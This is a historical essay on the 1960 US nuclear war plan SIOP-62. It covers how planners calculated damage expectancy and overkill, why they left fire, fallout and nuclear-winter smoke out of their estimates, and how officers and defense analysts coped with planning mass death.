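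The timing made the plan hard to change. A bomber crew's chance of getting through depended on someone else having already bombed the radar station along the route. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole." It had fourteen options, but these differed only in how long the forces had to prepare. A president could hold back strikes on particular Eastern European countries, except on their defenses, and could in principle spare the cities. But the Joint Chiefs warned that carrying out only part of the plan would mean accepting "certain grave risks."

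On December 1 and 2, 1960, Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders went to Omaha to review the result. Burke described the presentation as very comprehensive and very smooth. The reviewers were under great pressure to approve the plan, and they did so on the strength of Power's briefing, without studying the plan itself. The target list would not be available for several more days. Almost all the questions came from Gates and naval officers. Burke thought approval was justified because Navy people had worked on the plan and everyone agreed it was better than what it replaced, but this was the rushed review he had warned Eisenhower about in August.

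### Damage expectancy

The calculation at the center of this work is simple enough to do by hand. In the words of Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), damage expectancy is the "probability of achieving a given degree of damage", taking account of everything that could go wrong on the way as well as the effects of the weapon. Eden gives the formula that planners used later in the Cold War:

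DE = PA × PD

PA is the probability that the weapon arrives and explodes. PD is the probability that it then does the required damage, which depends on its power and accuracy and on how strong the target is. PA is itself a product:

PA = pre-launch survival × reliability × penetration

The weapon must survive any enemy attack before launch, then work properly, then get past the defenses. (In SIOP-62 itself, the planners worked with assurance of delivery and left out a specific factor for the survival of bases, though they knew that many bases would come under attack.)

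Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomber has a 0.9 chance of surviving on the ground, a 0.8 chance that it and its bomb work, and a 0.9 chance of getting through. PA is then about 0.65. If the bomb has a 0.9 chance of doing severe damage once it explodes, the damage expectancy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.58. This is far below 90 percent, even though each of the individual chances is fairly high.

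The remedy is to send more weapons. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that all fail is 0.42 for one weapon, 0.42 × 0.42 for two, and so on.

| Weapons assigned | Chance of severe damage | Goal this is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | |
| 2 | 83% | |
| 3 | 93% | 90% |
| 4 | just under 97% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

Even a seemingly small increase in the goal, from 90 to 97 percent, takes two more bombs for every such target. Burke referred to this when he wrote that at high assurance levels "the flat part of the curve is reached."

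The required minimum assurance of delivery for SIOP-62 was 75 percent, but the finished plan averaged 85 percent. For the first 200 ground zeros, the figure went as high as 97 percent, according to evidence from the historian David Alan Rosenberg in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

Cautious estimates have a similar effect. If all four probabilities in the example are 0.95, two weapons are enough to meet a 90 percent goal, but if all four are 0.85, the goal requires four weapons. A planner who lowers each estimate by 0.1 to be safe therefore doubles the size of the attack without explicitly deciding to.

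The planners of SIOP-62 made allowances of this kind. They assumed that 1 percent of aircraft would be lost for every 100 nautical miles flown over areas with unknown defenses. For low-level flights, they subtracted another 1 percent per 100 miles for unknown hazards, a deduction they called the "clobber factor." Over 1,000 miles, the two deductions together cut a bomber's assumed chance of arriving by nearly a fifth. Critics from the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the method gave enemy forces a high probability of success and American forces a low one.

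A planner who sends extra bombs in case some fail must also expect most of them to explode. In the example with three weapons, about two would explode on average, and the chance that all three would is more than one in four. Burke wanted new criteria so that planners could be sure of destroying targets "once instead of several times."

Treating each weapon's failure as independent of the others was also an assumption. A design fault could disable every missile of one type, and a night of bad weather could stop every aircraft that lacked radar bombing equipment. The planners therefore aimed different kinds of weapon from different bases at the same target, and backed up each missile with a bomb delivered by aircraft. This was sensible, but it gave them another reason to assign more weapons to a target.

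The formula does not include the number of people killed. Eden explains that planners did not regard civilians as an objective, so civilian deaths had no place in the categories they worked with. Planners had to achieve the damage goals as efficiently as possible, and they could do so without knowing whether anyone lived near the target. Gates's draft instructions listed what the staff had to send the Joint Chiefs every year. The list covered the targets, the weapons for each ground zero, and a summary of damage by country for each category of "essential enemy resources," but not an estimate of deaths. This may be why Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues believed that nobody had ever made one.

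The closest thing to a limit on harm to people was a set of maximum radiation doses for friendly countries and parts of Eastern Europe. Planners reworked the plan several times to reduce fallout at selected checkpoints, mostly by exploding weapons in the air instead of on the ground. It is unclear whether they succeeded. The 1964 SAC history reports that SIOP-62 stayed within the limits, but Burr found in the earlier SAC history that the radiation would have exceeded them. In any case, when planning for damage, they assumed that many weapons would fail and assigned about three to each aiming point, but they calculated fallout as if only one would explode there.

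### Rubble, gravel and dust

Planners also had to achieve more drastic damage than the official terms suggest. Their manuals distinguish light, moderate and severe damage, which Kristensen and Norris, in *Reviewing Nuclear Guidance*, translate as "rubble", "gravel" and "dust." That is a little loose, since the standard handbook, quoted by Eden, describes a moderately damaged concrete building as having cracked walls and a permanently distorted frame. Such a building is unusable but still standing. Burke saw photographs of moderate damage at the Omaha meeting and thought it "looked to be pretty severe."

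SIOP-62 generally required severe damage, enough that a factory would need complete rebuilding. Kristensen and Norris point out that if the guidance requires severe damage where moderate damage would do, planners need more warheads, or more accurate or more powerful ones.

*U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (National Security Archive, 2004) contains the best-known illustration. Under the plan's criteria, a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki would receive three weapons of 80 kilotons each. One bomb of about 22 kilotons devastated Nagasaki in 1945, so the plan called for roughly eleven times the explosive power. This was partly because planners assigned spare weapons in case some failed, and partly because they required severe damage from blast alone, without counting fire.

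### What caused the overkill?

Vice Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy at the JSTPS from 1962, blamed SAC's ambition. In a 1980 interview that Burr quotes, he said that SAC people "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough." He said overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created the need for more forces and a larger budget.

In August 1960, before the planning started, Burke told Gates that weapons requirements, force levels and "the whole budget procedure" could change radically if nobody analyzed the plan properly, as he recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He feared that SAC would gain control over spending that no one else could review. Kistiakowsky wrote that if planners used the same wasteful methods for the smaller force that would survive a Soviet surprise attack, they could produce "evidence" that the country had too few weapons. Targeting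 criteria did influence orders for bombs. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a study of how many bombs of one type the stockpile would need for hardened targets, with separate answers for damage expectancies of 90, 80, 70 and 50 percent.

Power's conduct did not help his case. He opposed new guidance for the next plan, and in August 1961 he stopped his staff's hand-played war games of SIOP-62 and had the information destroyed. He cited security, because civilian contractors had taken part in a similar Navy game.

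But Johnson and Burke were both admirals, and the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money. A short target list would have suited the Navy, whose new missile submarines could cover only a limited number of targets. The SAC history also records how Power settled disputes over planning factors for the following plan, and his decisions do not fit the simplest version of Johnson's theory. SAC's representative usually argued for the more pessimistic number. For example, he wanted to assume that 5 percent of missile warheads would be duds, while the working committee proposed 2.7 percent, and Power chose 2.7. Power also dropped the clobber factor and halved the allowance for unknown defenses. Of the seven disputes in which the history gives SAC's position, he sided with SAC in one, split the difference in one and ruled against SAC in five. He had heard a year of criticism by then, and SAC's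 own historians wrote the account, but a commander who cared only about inflating requirements would have decided differently.

Rosenberg offered another explanation in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983). In his account, the plans grew because planners kept applying their rules as the target list and the stockpile expanded, and nobody above them set an effective limit. On this view, SAC could have produced overkill without intending to.

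Much of the record supports him. Kistiakowsky disliked the plan but found that the staff was following its directives, and he recommended putting it into effect as the best that could be expected in the circumstances. The Pacific commander's representative complained that, under this method, planners found a use for every available weapon and committed them all to the largest possible first blow. Participants at Omaha questioned whether all these forces were necessary and whether it would be wiser to keep some back, but using every weapon was, in Burke's words, "entirely within the ground rules."

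The rules don't fully explain the plan, because they required only 75 percent assurance and the staff delivered 85. SAC's habits and interests probably influenced that choice, since its officers filled nearly all the key positions. Power thought it better "to err on the side of being pessimistic" about American capabilities. That attitude is reasonable for someone responsible for winning a battle, and it made the plan bigger every time he or his staff applied it.

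The historian Edward Kaplan is more sympathetic to the planners. In *To Kill Nations* (2015), he treats the single massive strike as a reasoned response to the conditions they faced. They might have fifteen minutes' warning, and they had poor intelligence about where Soviet weapons were and little experience of how missiles would perform. Even Burke conceded that this inexperience with missiles probably made it reasonable to back up each one with a bomber. When McNamara's office pressed the senior commanders in 1961 for ways to spare cities, they argued similarly that the capability to avoid population centers did not yet exist. Selective attacks would also require communications to keep working after the war had begun, and Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Johnson's predecessor as deputy director, doubted that they would.

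This is a good defense of having a prearranged plan and of sending more than one weapon to a Soviet missile site, but a weaker defense of the plan's size. If short warning were the main reason for the extra weapons, planners should have needed fewer per target when they had plenty of warning, because more of the force would survive to take off. In SIOP-62 they assigned more. The alert force, launching with almost no notice, would have sent about 1,700 weapons to 725 targets, or 2.4 for each, while the full force, with at least fourteen hours to prepare, would have sent about 3.1 for each. The planners gave the follow-on bombers targets because the bombers were available, which Rosenberg's explanation predicts and Kaplan's doesn't.

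The defense is weakest for the cities. A Soviet bomber base that survived the first blow could still destroy an American city, so planners had reason to send a second or third weapon to make sure the base was destroyed. Factories posed no such danger in the first 24 hours, the only period Eisenhower had asked the plan to cover. Yet the plan required a 90 percent probability of severely damaging half the floor space in major urban areas.

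## What did the calculations leave out?

American planners measured the destructive power of a nuclear weapon almost entirely by its blast, the wave of compressed air that knocks down buildings. They left out fire, although a large weapon over a city would probably burn a wider area than it flattened. When the JSTPS calculated damage expectancy, it counted a factory as still standing if it would survive the blast, even if it would then burn down.

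Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) is about how nuclear planners came to leave fire damage out of their calculations. In *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, Burr (2004) presents documents from the period alongside her argument. According to Burr, the omission led planners to underestimate how many civilians their weapons would kill, and to ask for more weapons than they needed because each one appeared less destructive than it would be.

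### One weapon over a city

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion starts fires across a whole city within seconds. The hot air rises and draws in cooler air from every side, and the fires merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Its winds are stronger than a hurricane's and hotter than boiling water, so people in basement shelters suffocate or die of heat.

*What would happen if an 800-kiloton nuclear warhead detonated above midtown Manhattan?* (Starr, Eden and Postol, 2015) works through an example on a clear day. About 700 Russian missile warheads have the same yield as the one in the example, which explodes slightly more than a mile up, a height that maximizes the effect of its blast.

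| Distance | Blast | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 miles | Crushes even heavily built concrete structures | Inside the mass fire |
| 3 miles | Destroys houses and at least heavily damages high-rises | Inside the mass fire, with over five times the heat felt at the edge of the Hiroshima fire |
| 5.35 miles | Breaks windows, doors and interior walls, but does little structural damage to heavy buildings | Inside the mass fire, with twice the heat at the edge of the Hiroshima fire |
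| 6 to 7 miles | Breaks windows and some walls and doors | The mass fire could reach this far |
| 9 miles | Breaks windows and some walls and doors | Burns to exposed skin, but no mass fire |

A planner who counted only blast would credit this warhead with almost no damage to a concrete office building 5.35 miles away. Yet Starr and colleagues expect a firestorm to engulf the building within tens of minutes and kill everyone inside.

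The difference is greater in area than in distance, because area grows with the square of the radius. Blast that crushes concrete out to 2 miles covers about 13 square miles. The fire covers 90 to 152 square miles, or 7 to 12 times as much. Blast destroys ordinary houses out to 3 miles, and the fire covers only about three to five times that area, so the size of the omission depends on how strong the target is. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that studied weapons effects, estimated that fire reached two to five times as far as blast, which works out to 4 to 25 times the area.

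Deaths would rise by a much smaller factor, since cities are less densely populated toward the edges and many people in the fire zone would die of other causes. In a passage from *The Doomsday Machine* that Milan reproduces in *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates*, Ellsberg argues that counting fire would at least have doubled the Joint Chiefs' estimate of 600 million deaths, to a billion or more. This is too simple, because the Joint Chiefs already expected about half of all Soviet citizens to die, and doubling that would leave hardly anyone alive even in remote villages.

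Eden's best-known example is a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon and burning 40 to 65 square miles. (Burr gives the outer radius as 6.4 miles, but 65 square miles corresponds to about 4.6, so someone probably transposed the digits.) In *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review of the book, Zimmerman (2005) objected that a skilled planner would explode the weapon higher to get more blast, and that blast had destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire did. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that he had misdescribed her example as a 100-kiloton bomb at ground level.

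Zimmerman was right that burst height matters, but the Manhattan example uses a height chosen for blast, and the fire still reaches further than the blast. Hiroshima is also a poor test for the weapons of the 1960s, because the bomb dropped there was only about 15 kilotons. Zimmerman himself wrote that weapons above roughly 100 kilotons are useful mainly for starting fires.

### How blast became predictable

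Eden attributes the omission to what she calls an organizational frame, an organization's settled way of defining and solving problems. An organization hires people and pays for research to solve the problems it already works on. It gets better at solving them, and the problems it has neglected then look too poorly understood to be worth attempting.

The Air Force's approach to bomb damage came from its Second World War doctrine of precision bombing, which aimed to destroy particular installations. According to *Whole World on Fire*, the Belfer Center's summary of the book, this doctrine led to very good predictions of blast damage but, for many years, no predictions of fire damage. After the war, American survey teams went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki to measure what the bombs had done to buildings. The physicist Harold Brode studied blast for decades before turning to fire. In *Book Review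 on Fire*, a letter defending Eden, Brode (2005) recalls that several of the surveyors were annoyed because fire damage made it harder for them to assess the blast.

By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage to different kinds of structure with considerable accuracy. Civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock helped develop it. Brode says nobody with comparable expertise in fire took part. In March 1953, testers in Nevada exploded a bomb near a house and took a famous series of photographs as the blast tore it apart. They had made the house highly fire-resistant so that flames would not spoil the measurement.

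Zimmerman points out in the planners' defense that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably before the 1980s. That is true, but Eden set out to explain why they couldn't. Brode agrees with her that early targeting might have been different if the government had put as much effort into fire as into blast.

The habit of leaving out fire spread beyond the Air Force. In 1957 Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, warned Secretary of State Dulles that SAC's plans would cause tremendous destruction, with tens of millions of Russian casualties. He supported this by calculating how much blast pressure the planned megatonnage would produce if spread over the area of Russia. He didn't mention fire, even though he wanted to impress Dulles with the horror of the plans.

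### "Fire is gravy"

RAND's 1952 analysis of the hydrogen bomb, the one that warned of national suicide, predicted that a five-megaton weapon would cause a firestorm out to four miles. In 1960 three of the most senior people who reviewed SIOP-62 raised the omission of fire. Burke wrote that "it is certain that there will be many firestorms." Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the planning staff had ignored heat, fire and fallout. Gates had a general write to Power that counting only blast might be inflating the number of weapons required, but Gates left office less than two months later.

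The JSTPS gave its answer in a staff study of June 1961, most of which is still secret. The staff wrote that the spread of fire depended on a number of conditions and that firestorms "may or may not occur." They cited Nagasaki as a city that had not had one. Theodore Postol, an MIT scientist who co-wrote the Manhattan example, disagrees. He argues that Nagasaki did have a mass fire, but that it took a different shape because the sloping valley where the city lies acted as a fireplace and flue.

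Brode returned to the question in the late 1970s, and in 1983 he and Richard Small finished their first major study of fire for the Defense Nuclear Agency. Those who considered fire unpredictable generally modeled it as spreading from building to building, so every gap and gust of wind affected the result. Brode and Small instead analyzed the burning region as a whole. They argued that a nuclear weapon starts so many fires at once that a large area fire is sure to follow, and that predictions of its extent can be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions." In *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden writes that she found this convincing for larger weapons in or near cities under most weather conditions, including most rain, fog and snow.

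Brode's group later developed a method for adding fire to the vulnerability numbers. It came close to adoption, but in 1992 the JSTPS decided against it, and its deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, cancelled further research. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said. He thought it made everything worse and saw no particular need to measure it. Official interest seems to have revived later in the decade. A document list at the Nautilus Institute includes an 83-page guide to nuclear fire that Brode wrote for a Pentagon agency in 2000.

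The science is less settled than Eden's book suggests. She acknowledges that she chose to treat it as settled, although another group of researchers disputed Brode's findings. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still counts fire among the most uncertain parts of the subject. Blast can put out flames as well as start them, collapsed buildings burn differently from standing ones, and the fires of the 1940s may be a poor guide to how modern cities would burn.

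The planners had reason to doubt that anyone could predict fire precisely, but much less reason to set it at zero. Their "clobber factor" for low-flying bombers shows that they could put a number on something they did not understand. Both choices reflect pessimism about American weapons. An officer who has to be sure of destroying a factory can safely ignore fire, because any fire will only help. For someone estimating how many people will die, ignoring it is the least cautious assumption. Colley's remark is a reasonable answer to the officer's problem, but it does not address the problem of estimating deaths.

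### Fallout and "bonus" damage

Officials counted fallout in some studies and not in others. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee attributed more than half the deaths in its 1959 report to radiation, while the JSTPS left fallout out of the damage it expected its weapons to do and considered it only as a danger to friendly countries. In 1969, officials preparing for arms control talks estimated scores of millions of deaths on both sides from blast alone. According to Burr, they acknowledged that this was an underestimate, because radiation and mass fires were certain to kill many more. The 1959 and 1969 figures count different causes of death, so comparing them would not show whether nuclear war had become more or less deadly.

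The subcommittee's 1957 report used the term "bonus" damage, which was another way to keep foreseeable destruction out of the calculations. According to the National Security Archive, the word implied that the damage was unplanned but useful. Planners who used it did not have to reduce their weapons requirements to account for the damage or regard the deaths as something they had chosen.

John Morse, a former nuclear planner at the US European Command, saw the problem with describing some weapons effects as additional. In February 1957 he wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that with megaton weapons, these effects "may be as great or greater than primary damage."

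These categories persisted. Eden describes a war plan briefing where an officer presented the percentage of each type of target that American forces would destroy. Someone in the audience asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations," and continued with his slides.

### Smoke

The largest omission was smoke, which nobody had thought of. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires of a nuclear war would fill the air with it. The next year Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated how the smoke might affect temperatures. Soot that rises above the weather blocks the sun for years, because rain cannot wash it out. In their main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons cooled land surfaces to minus 20°C within about a month, an effect they called nuclear winter.

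Their model was crude because it had only one dimension and left out important feedbacks. Many later studies found less drastic effects, though most still found serious ones. But scientists at Livermore, one of the government's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, reached broadly similar results in an internal study in August 1983. They estimated that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the interiors of continents by up to 30°C. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a repost of a National Security Archive article, reports that the possibility had never occurred to Livermore's founder, Edward Teller. Teller looked for ways to refute the theory but eventually conceded that nobody had ruled it out.

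War planners did not calculate fires, so they had no reason to calculate smoke, and it is not surprising that they missed the smoke's effect on the climate.

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered a report from the Defense Department, which concluded in 1985 that climate effects "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. The report rejected the idea that the prospect of a ruined climate would deter the Soviet Union by itself and so allow the United States to relax. Another report to the Pentagon that year raised questions about targeting and civil defense, but the civil defense agency told a reporter that it had not examined the long-range implications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, a report by Congress's auditors, called the theory plausible and noted how little anyone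 knew about fire and smoke.

People on every side found support in nuclear winter for what they already believed. Sagan, who opposed the arms race, called for deep cuts in the arsenals. President Reagan saw an argument for missile defense, and Soviet officials cited it as a reason for Washington to accept their arms control proposals. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) could not establish that either government changed its nuclear policy or strategy as a result. They attribute the later loss of official interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to scientific uncertainty, the lack of practical remedies and the mixing of science with politics. They add that a government that publicized the danger might look too frightened to use its own weapons, which would weaken deterrence.

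Research on nuclear winter resumed in 2007, mostly on a war between India and Pakistan. One group calculated that such a war would cool the planet by as much as 1.6°C. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, the other weapons design laboratory, simulated the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. The two groups disagreed about how much there was to burn and whether a firestorm would form, and the results depend heavily on both. Burke and the JSTPS had disagreed about the same questions in 1960.

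Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists divide by employer, with the weapons laboratories playing down the danger because they benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture. The argument has some merit, but it fits Livermore poorly. Livermore's 1983 study supported the nuclear winter hypothesis, and in 2020 its scientists found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, although a shorter-lived one than the university researchers expected.

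The National Academies' 2025 report, which Congress requested in the defense act for 2021, was supposed to resolve this. The committee reviewed the research but did no modeling of its own, and it mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. It concluded that gaps in data and models "fundamentally constrain" any precise forecast, and it recommended that scientists run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the advice at the launch was to concentrate less on extreme cases. Congress had left fallout out of the assignment, so even this attempt at a comprehensive assessment omits one of the main causes of death. Ross reports that the Defense Department's own assessments have covered only "prompt military effects" such as blast and local fallout. The United States abstained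 in the vote to create a United Nations panel that is due to publish a broader study in 2027.

### Concealment or routine?

Ellsberg wrote that the planners had "deliberately omitted" fire. The 1961 staff study discusses the decision, so they knew they were leaving it out. That doesn't show that they did it to hide the death toll.

The best evidence of concealment is in Morse's letter. He wrote that a Pentagon study had questioned the habit of overlooking bonus effects and had found that smaller weapons could do the same job. The Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study, he said, and destroyed every copy. If so, someone wanted to keep the calculation from other officials, probably because of rivalry between the services rather than fear of what the public would think. The study threatened the case for very large bombs, and Burr thinks it was a forerunner of an Army and Navy attack on Air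 Force planning later that year. Unredacted reports that two NASA scientists who worked with Sagan on nuclear winter also faced institutional pressure not to present their findings.

The basic facts about fire were public. The physicist Hans Bethe published maps comparing the effects of a 10-kiloton and a 10-megaton bomb in *Scientific American* in 1950, and the Pentagon paid for Brode's research. Eden found no sign that planners had avoided the subject because they thought it too horrible or feared a public reaction, though she allows that a closer study of senior officers might find some. Brode doubts that there was a conspiracy and would like to think he was involved closely enough to have noticed one. Zimmerman, who accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy, blamed secrecy and inertia, which is close to what she had argued.

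The evidence therefore favors routine as the explanation, at least until the early 1980s. Individual officials knew about fire, but the planning staff had no number for it that fitted their method and had never paid anyone to produce one. After Brode's work, they could no longer give that reason. By 1992 they had a method for including fire but rejected it because they did not think it would help them do their job. Secrecy made it easier to keep leaving fire out, because the fire scientists who might have objected could not see the calculations.

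## How could officers who dreaded nuclear war plan it every day?

For most of the Cold War, the officers who revised the SIOP worked three stories underground, in an annex beneath the front lawn of SAC headquarters that people there called the basement or the "mole hole." Eden used documents and conversations with people in nuclear planning to work out how decent officers could do that job. The government official who told her about wanting to shake colleagues in the first weeks said in 1988 that the feeling ended because anyone who works on targeting for long enough has to "stop thinking about what executing one of those options really means." The official did not see how someone who kept thinking about it could live with it.

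### Eden's five explanations

Eden offers five explanations. Two are reasons planners could give for believing the work was right, namely that the plan would deter a war and that they did not intend to kill civilians. The other three concern careers, daily tasks and jokes, which could keep a planner working even if he doubted both reasons.

Planners saw the plans mainly as a deterrent, so an officer who dreaded nuclear war could see careful planning as the best thing he could do to prevent one. This is the only one of the explanations in which dread is a reason to work harder.

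The planners knew that a nuclear war would kill many civilians. But they described civilians as "not objective to" the plan, meaning that nobody chose a target in order to kill them. The planners also had procedures for withholding attacks on major cities. Moral philosophers draw a similar line between intended harm and harm that is only foreseen, but they usually add that the foreseen harm must be proportionate to the good the act achieves. It is hard to argue that 200 million deaths would meet that condition.

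This explanation also fits the late 1980s better than 1960. Nobody could have met SIOP-62's damage goals for urban industry without killing the people who lived around the factories. *Doomsday Delayed* (2008), John Rubel's memoir of his time as a Pentagon official, treats the plan as deliberately designed to kill civilians. The staff counted buildings and ignored people when they calculated damage, which supports Eden's account of what planners intended, though those intentions would have made little difference to anyone living near a target.

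Officers mostly cannot change the work their superiors give them, and leaving means giving up a career that takes at least twenty years to complete. They also depend on good performance reviews, and Eden says they sometimes find it prudent not to raise hard questions that nobody can answer. These pressures explain why planners kept quiet better than they explain how planners could bear the work, since an officer can keep quiet and still be miserable. They also don't explain why some planners retired from the military and came back to the mole hole as contractors, when they no longer had a military career to protect.

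The work itself left little room for thinking about people. Eden writes that in the planning procedures "it is as if people, and civilization, do not exist." Planners used linear programming, a mathematical technique for making the best use of limited resources, to get the highest damage expectancy from the warheads they had. Eden compares them to a delivery company that wants its packages to arrive as quickly as possible without getting battered. They then simulated the attack many times, with random weapon failures. If the goal was to severely damage 90 out of every 100 large industrial structures and the simulations averaged 70, they had to choose different warheads, add more or move the aiming points. An officer with that problem and a deadline would see reaching 90 as a good result.

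Planners also joked. They called targets ping pong balls, tennis shoe factories and toy manufacturers. One officer explained in 1989 that if the guidance called for attacks on toy production, planners had some leeway and could hit "the makers of baby rattles but not some other toy manufacturers." According to a former targeting officer, when planners noticed that a weapon would also damage something they had not meant to hit, they counted that damage if the guidance allowed it. Someone might then remark that this would make Soviet children very unhappy.

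Eden thinks that joking about an absurd target like a toy factory let planners treat the war as unreal while also acknowledging that the weapons would destroy far more than the official categories covered, including children and their toys. She compares the planners to surgeons, pathologists and meat packers, who joke similarly, and concludes that joking helped the planners show one another that they were decent people. That may be too generous. The jokes are good evidence that planners knew what the plan would do, but weaker evidence that it troubled them, because people also joke out of boredom or to fit in.

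The evidence for this is fairly thin. Eden's paper cites three anonymous conversations, dated between September 1988 and January 1990. At least one took place in Washington, although the office she describes was in Nebraska. By then President Reagan and the Soviet leader had jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." The officers of 1960 had more reason to believe in victory, so they may have needed less help to cope with the work. People who stay in such a job have usually found some way to live with it, so talking to them reveals little about how many others refused or left.

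William Astore, a retired officer, has since described something similar under his own name in *Have We Normalized Nuclear War?* (2025). He recalls starting work in 1985 at Cheyenne Mountain, a command post under 2,000 feet of granite in Colorado, where he tested software that tracked objects in orbit. During one exercise, he watched missile tracks on a screen cross the North Pole and end at American cities. He thinks it should have shaken him more than it did. "Rather than obsess about Armageddon, I submerged myself in routine," he writes. He also remembers joke posters about what to do in a nuclear attack, whose last step was to kiss your ass goodbye. Astore did not plan attacks, and he wrote this forty years later as an opponent of the weapons, but his memories, from a different base and a different job, fit Eden's account.

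### Learning to talk about nuclear war

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), Carol Cohn describes getting used to nuclear planning. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. She then spent a year at a university center on defense technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, interviewed graduate students and talked with "defense intellectuals," the civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government and developed the theory behind American nuclear strategy. She liked many of them, though she thought their work was deeply destructive.

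Cohn noticed the vocabulary first. Analysts called dead civilians "collateral damage." They called warheads "reentry vehicles," or RVs, the vehicle that delivered them a "bus," and the pattern in which they landed a "footprint." Submarine crews called their missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm." Much of the talk was also sexual, though Cohn warns against guessing at individual men's motives from images that came from the wider culture.

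An analyst who had seen the target list told Cohn that the Air Force "doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories." Cohn cites this as an example of language that hides death. The planners Eden writes about also joked about shoe factories, and she thinks such remarks mock the official language. Cohn mentions that the analyst said it wryly, which makes Eden's reading more likely in this case.

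When Cohn asked questions in plain English, the men responded as though she were ignorant or simpleminded, so she switched to phrases such as "escalation dominance" and got long, serious answers. But she could not express her own concerns in this language. The nearest thing to "peace" was "strategic stability," which meant a balance in the numbers and types of weapons. Within a few weeks she had stopped noticing the vocabulary and could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

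She doubted that blunter words would have changed much, because the theory itself was about weapons. She quotes an argument in which both sides have only single-warhead missiles. Destroying an enemy silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys, and "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." This is correct as a count of missiles, but by then the country under attack would have suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions, while the attacker's territory was still untouched. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker comes out ahead in the same count, because one missile can destroy five. Analysts therefore said that such missiles gave a country an "incentive" to strike first, without asking what it would gain from the war.

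Cohn stopped thinking about the victims even though most of Eden's explanations did not apply to her. She opposed the weapons, had no military career to protect, and had no damage goal to meet. Her experience does not show that she would have been willing to plan an attack, and she was one person among civilians at one center. She later became less sure that language was the main problem. By the end of her article, she was asking which people and institutions were responsible for the weapons, and how much this kind of reasoning influenced them.

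She also reports that talking about nuclear weapons was fun. The acronyms were snappy, and using them made people feel that they belonged to a powerful group and were in control. Astore remembers the allure of being close to so much destructive power. Eden mostly describes how planners coped with a burden, and her five explanations leave out the possibility that they enjoyed some of the work.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former antinuclear activist, studied the people who designed the bombs. For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he lived in Livermore, California, in the late 1980s and interviewed scientists from the weapons laboratory there, although he had no clearance to watch them at work. The scientists included liberals as well as conservatives, and they shared a belief that their weapons existed to prevent war. Gusterson thought years of secrecy, apprenticeship and nuclear testing had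 taught them to regard the work as ethical and the weapons as controllable, and he did not think they were suppressing guilty consciences. If he is right, belief in deterrence mattered more than Cohn's account suggests, at least among people who never had to choose a target.

### The people who objected

Rubel, an assistant director of research and engineering at the Defense Department, attended the Omaha briefing on SIOP-62 in December 1960. He later compared it to the Wannsee conference, the January 1942 meeting near Berlin where German officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. At both meetings, officials calmly reviewed an efficient plan for killing people on an enormous scale. The comparison is much weaker as a description of their purposes, because the men at Wannsee wanted the deaths and were already bringing them about, while the men in Omaha mostly hoped their plan would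 never be used.

General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, protested. The plan provided for attacks on China even if China had stayed out of the war. In Rubel's account, Shoup said that a plan that "murders 300 million Chinese when it might not even be their war" was not a good plan, and not the American way. He was the only general at the briefing who objected, according to Black Commentator's *Where Are Today's Eisenhowers, Butlers, and Shoups?*

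Burke, who was also there, disliked much of the plan. He wrote his admirals ten pages about the meeting, listing eleven matters that needed attention. In the declassified text, he mentions neither Shoup's protest nor the number of people who would die. In a postscript, he wrote that none of this had "anything to do with 'Merry Christmas'" and that he hoped they would all have one.

Rubel published his account 48 years after the meeting, so Burke's silence is a reason for some caution. But the evidence for Shoup's objection does not depend on Rubel's memory. The National Security Archive reports that Shoup, the Marine commandant, was concerned that the plan used "a single list of Sino-Soviet countries" and did not distinguish those at war with the United States from those that were not. The figure of 300 million Chinese deaths is more doubtful, since it is almost three times what the Joint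 Chiefs reported the following June. Shoup kept his post, and the plan took effect on April 1, 1961, with China still in it. As head of his service, he had less to fear from speaking up than a junior officer did.

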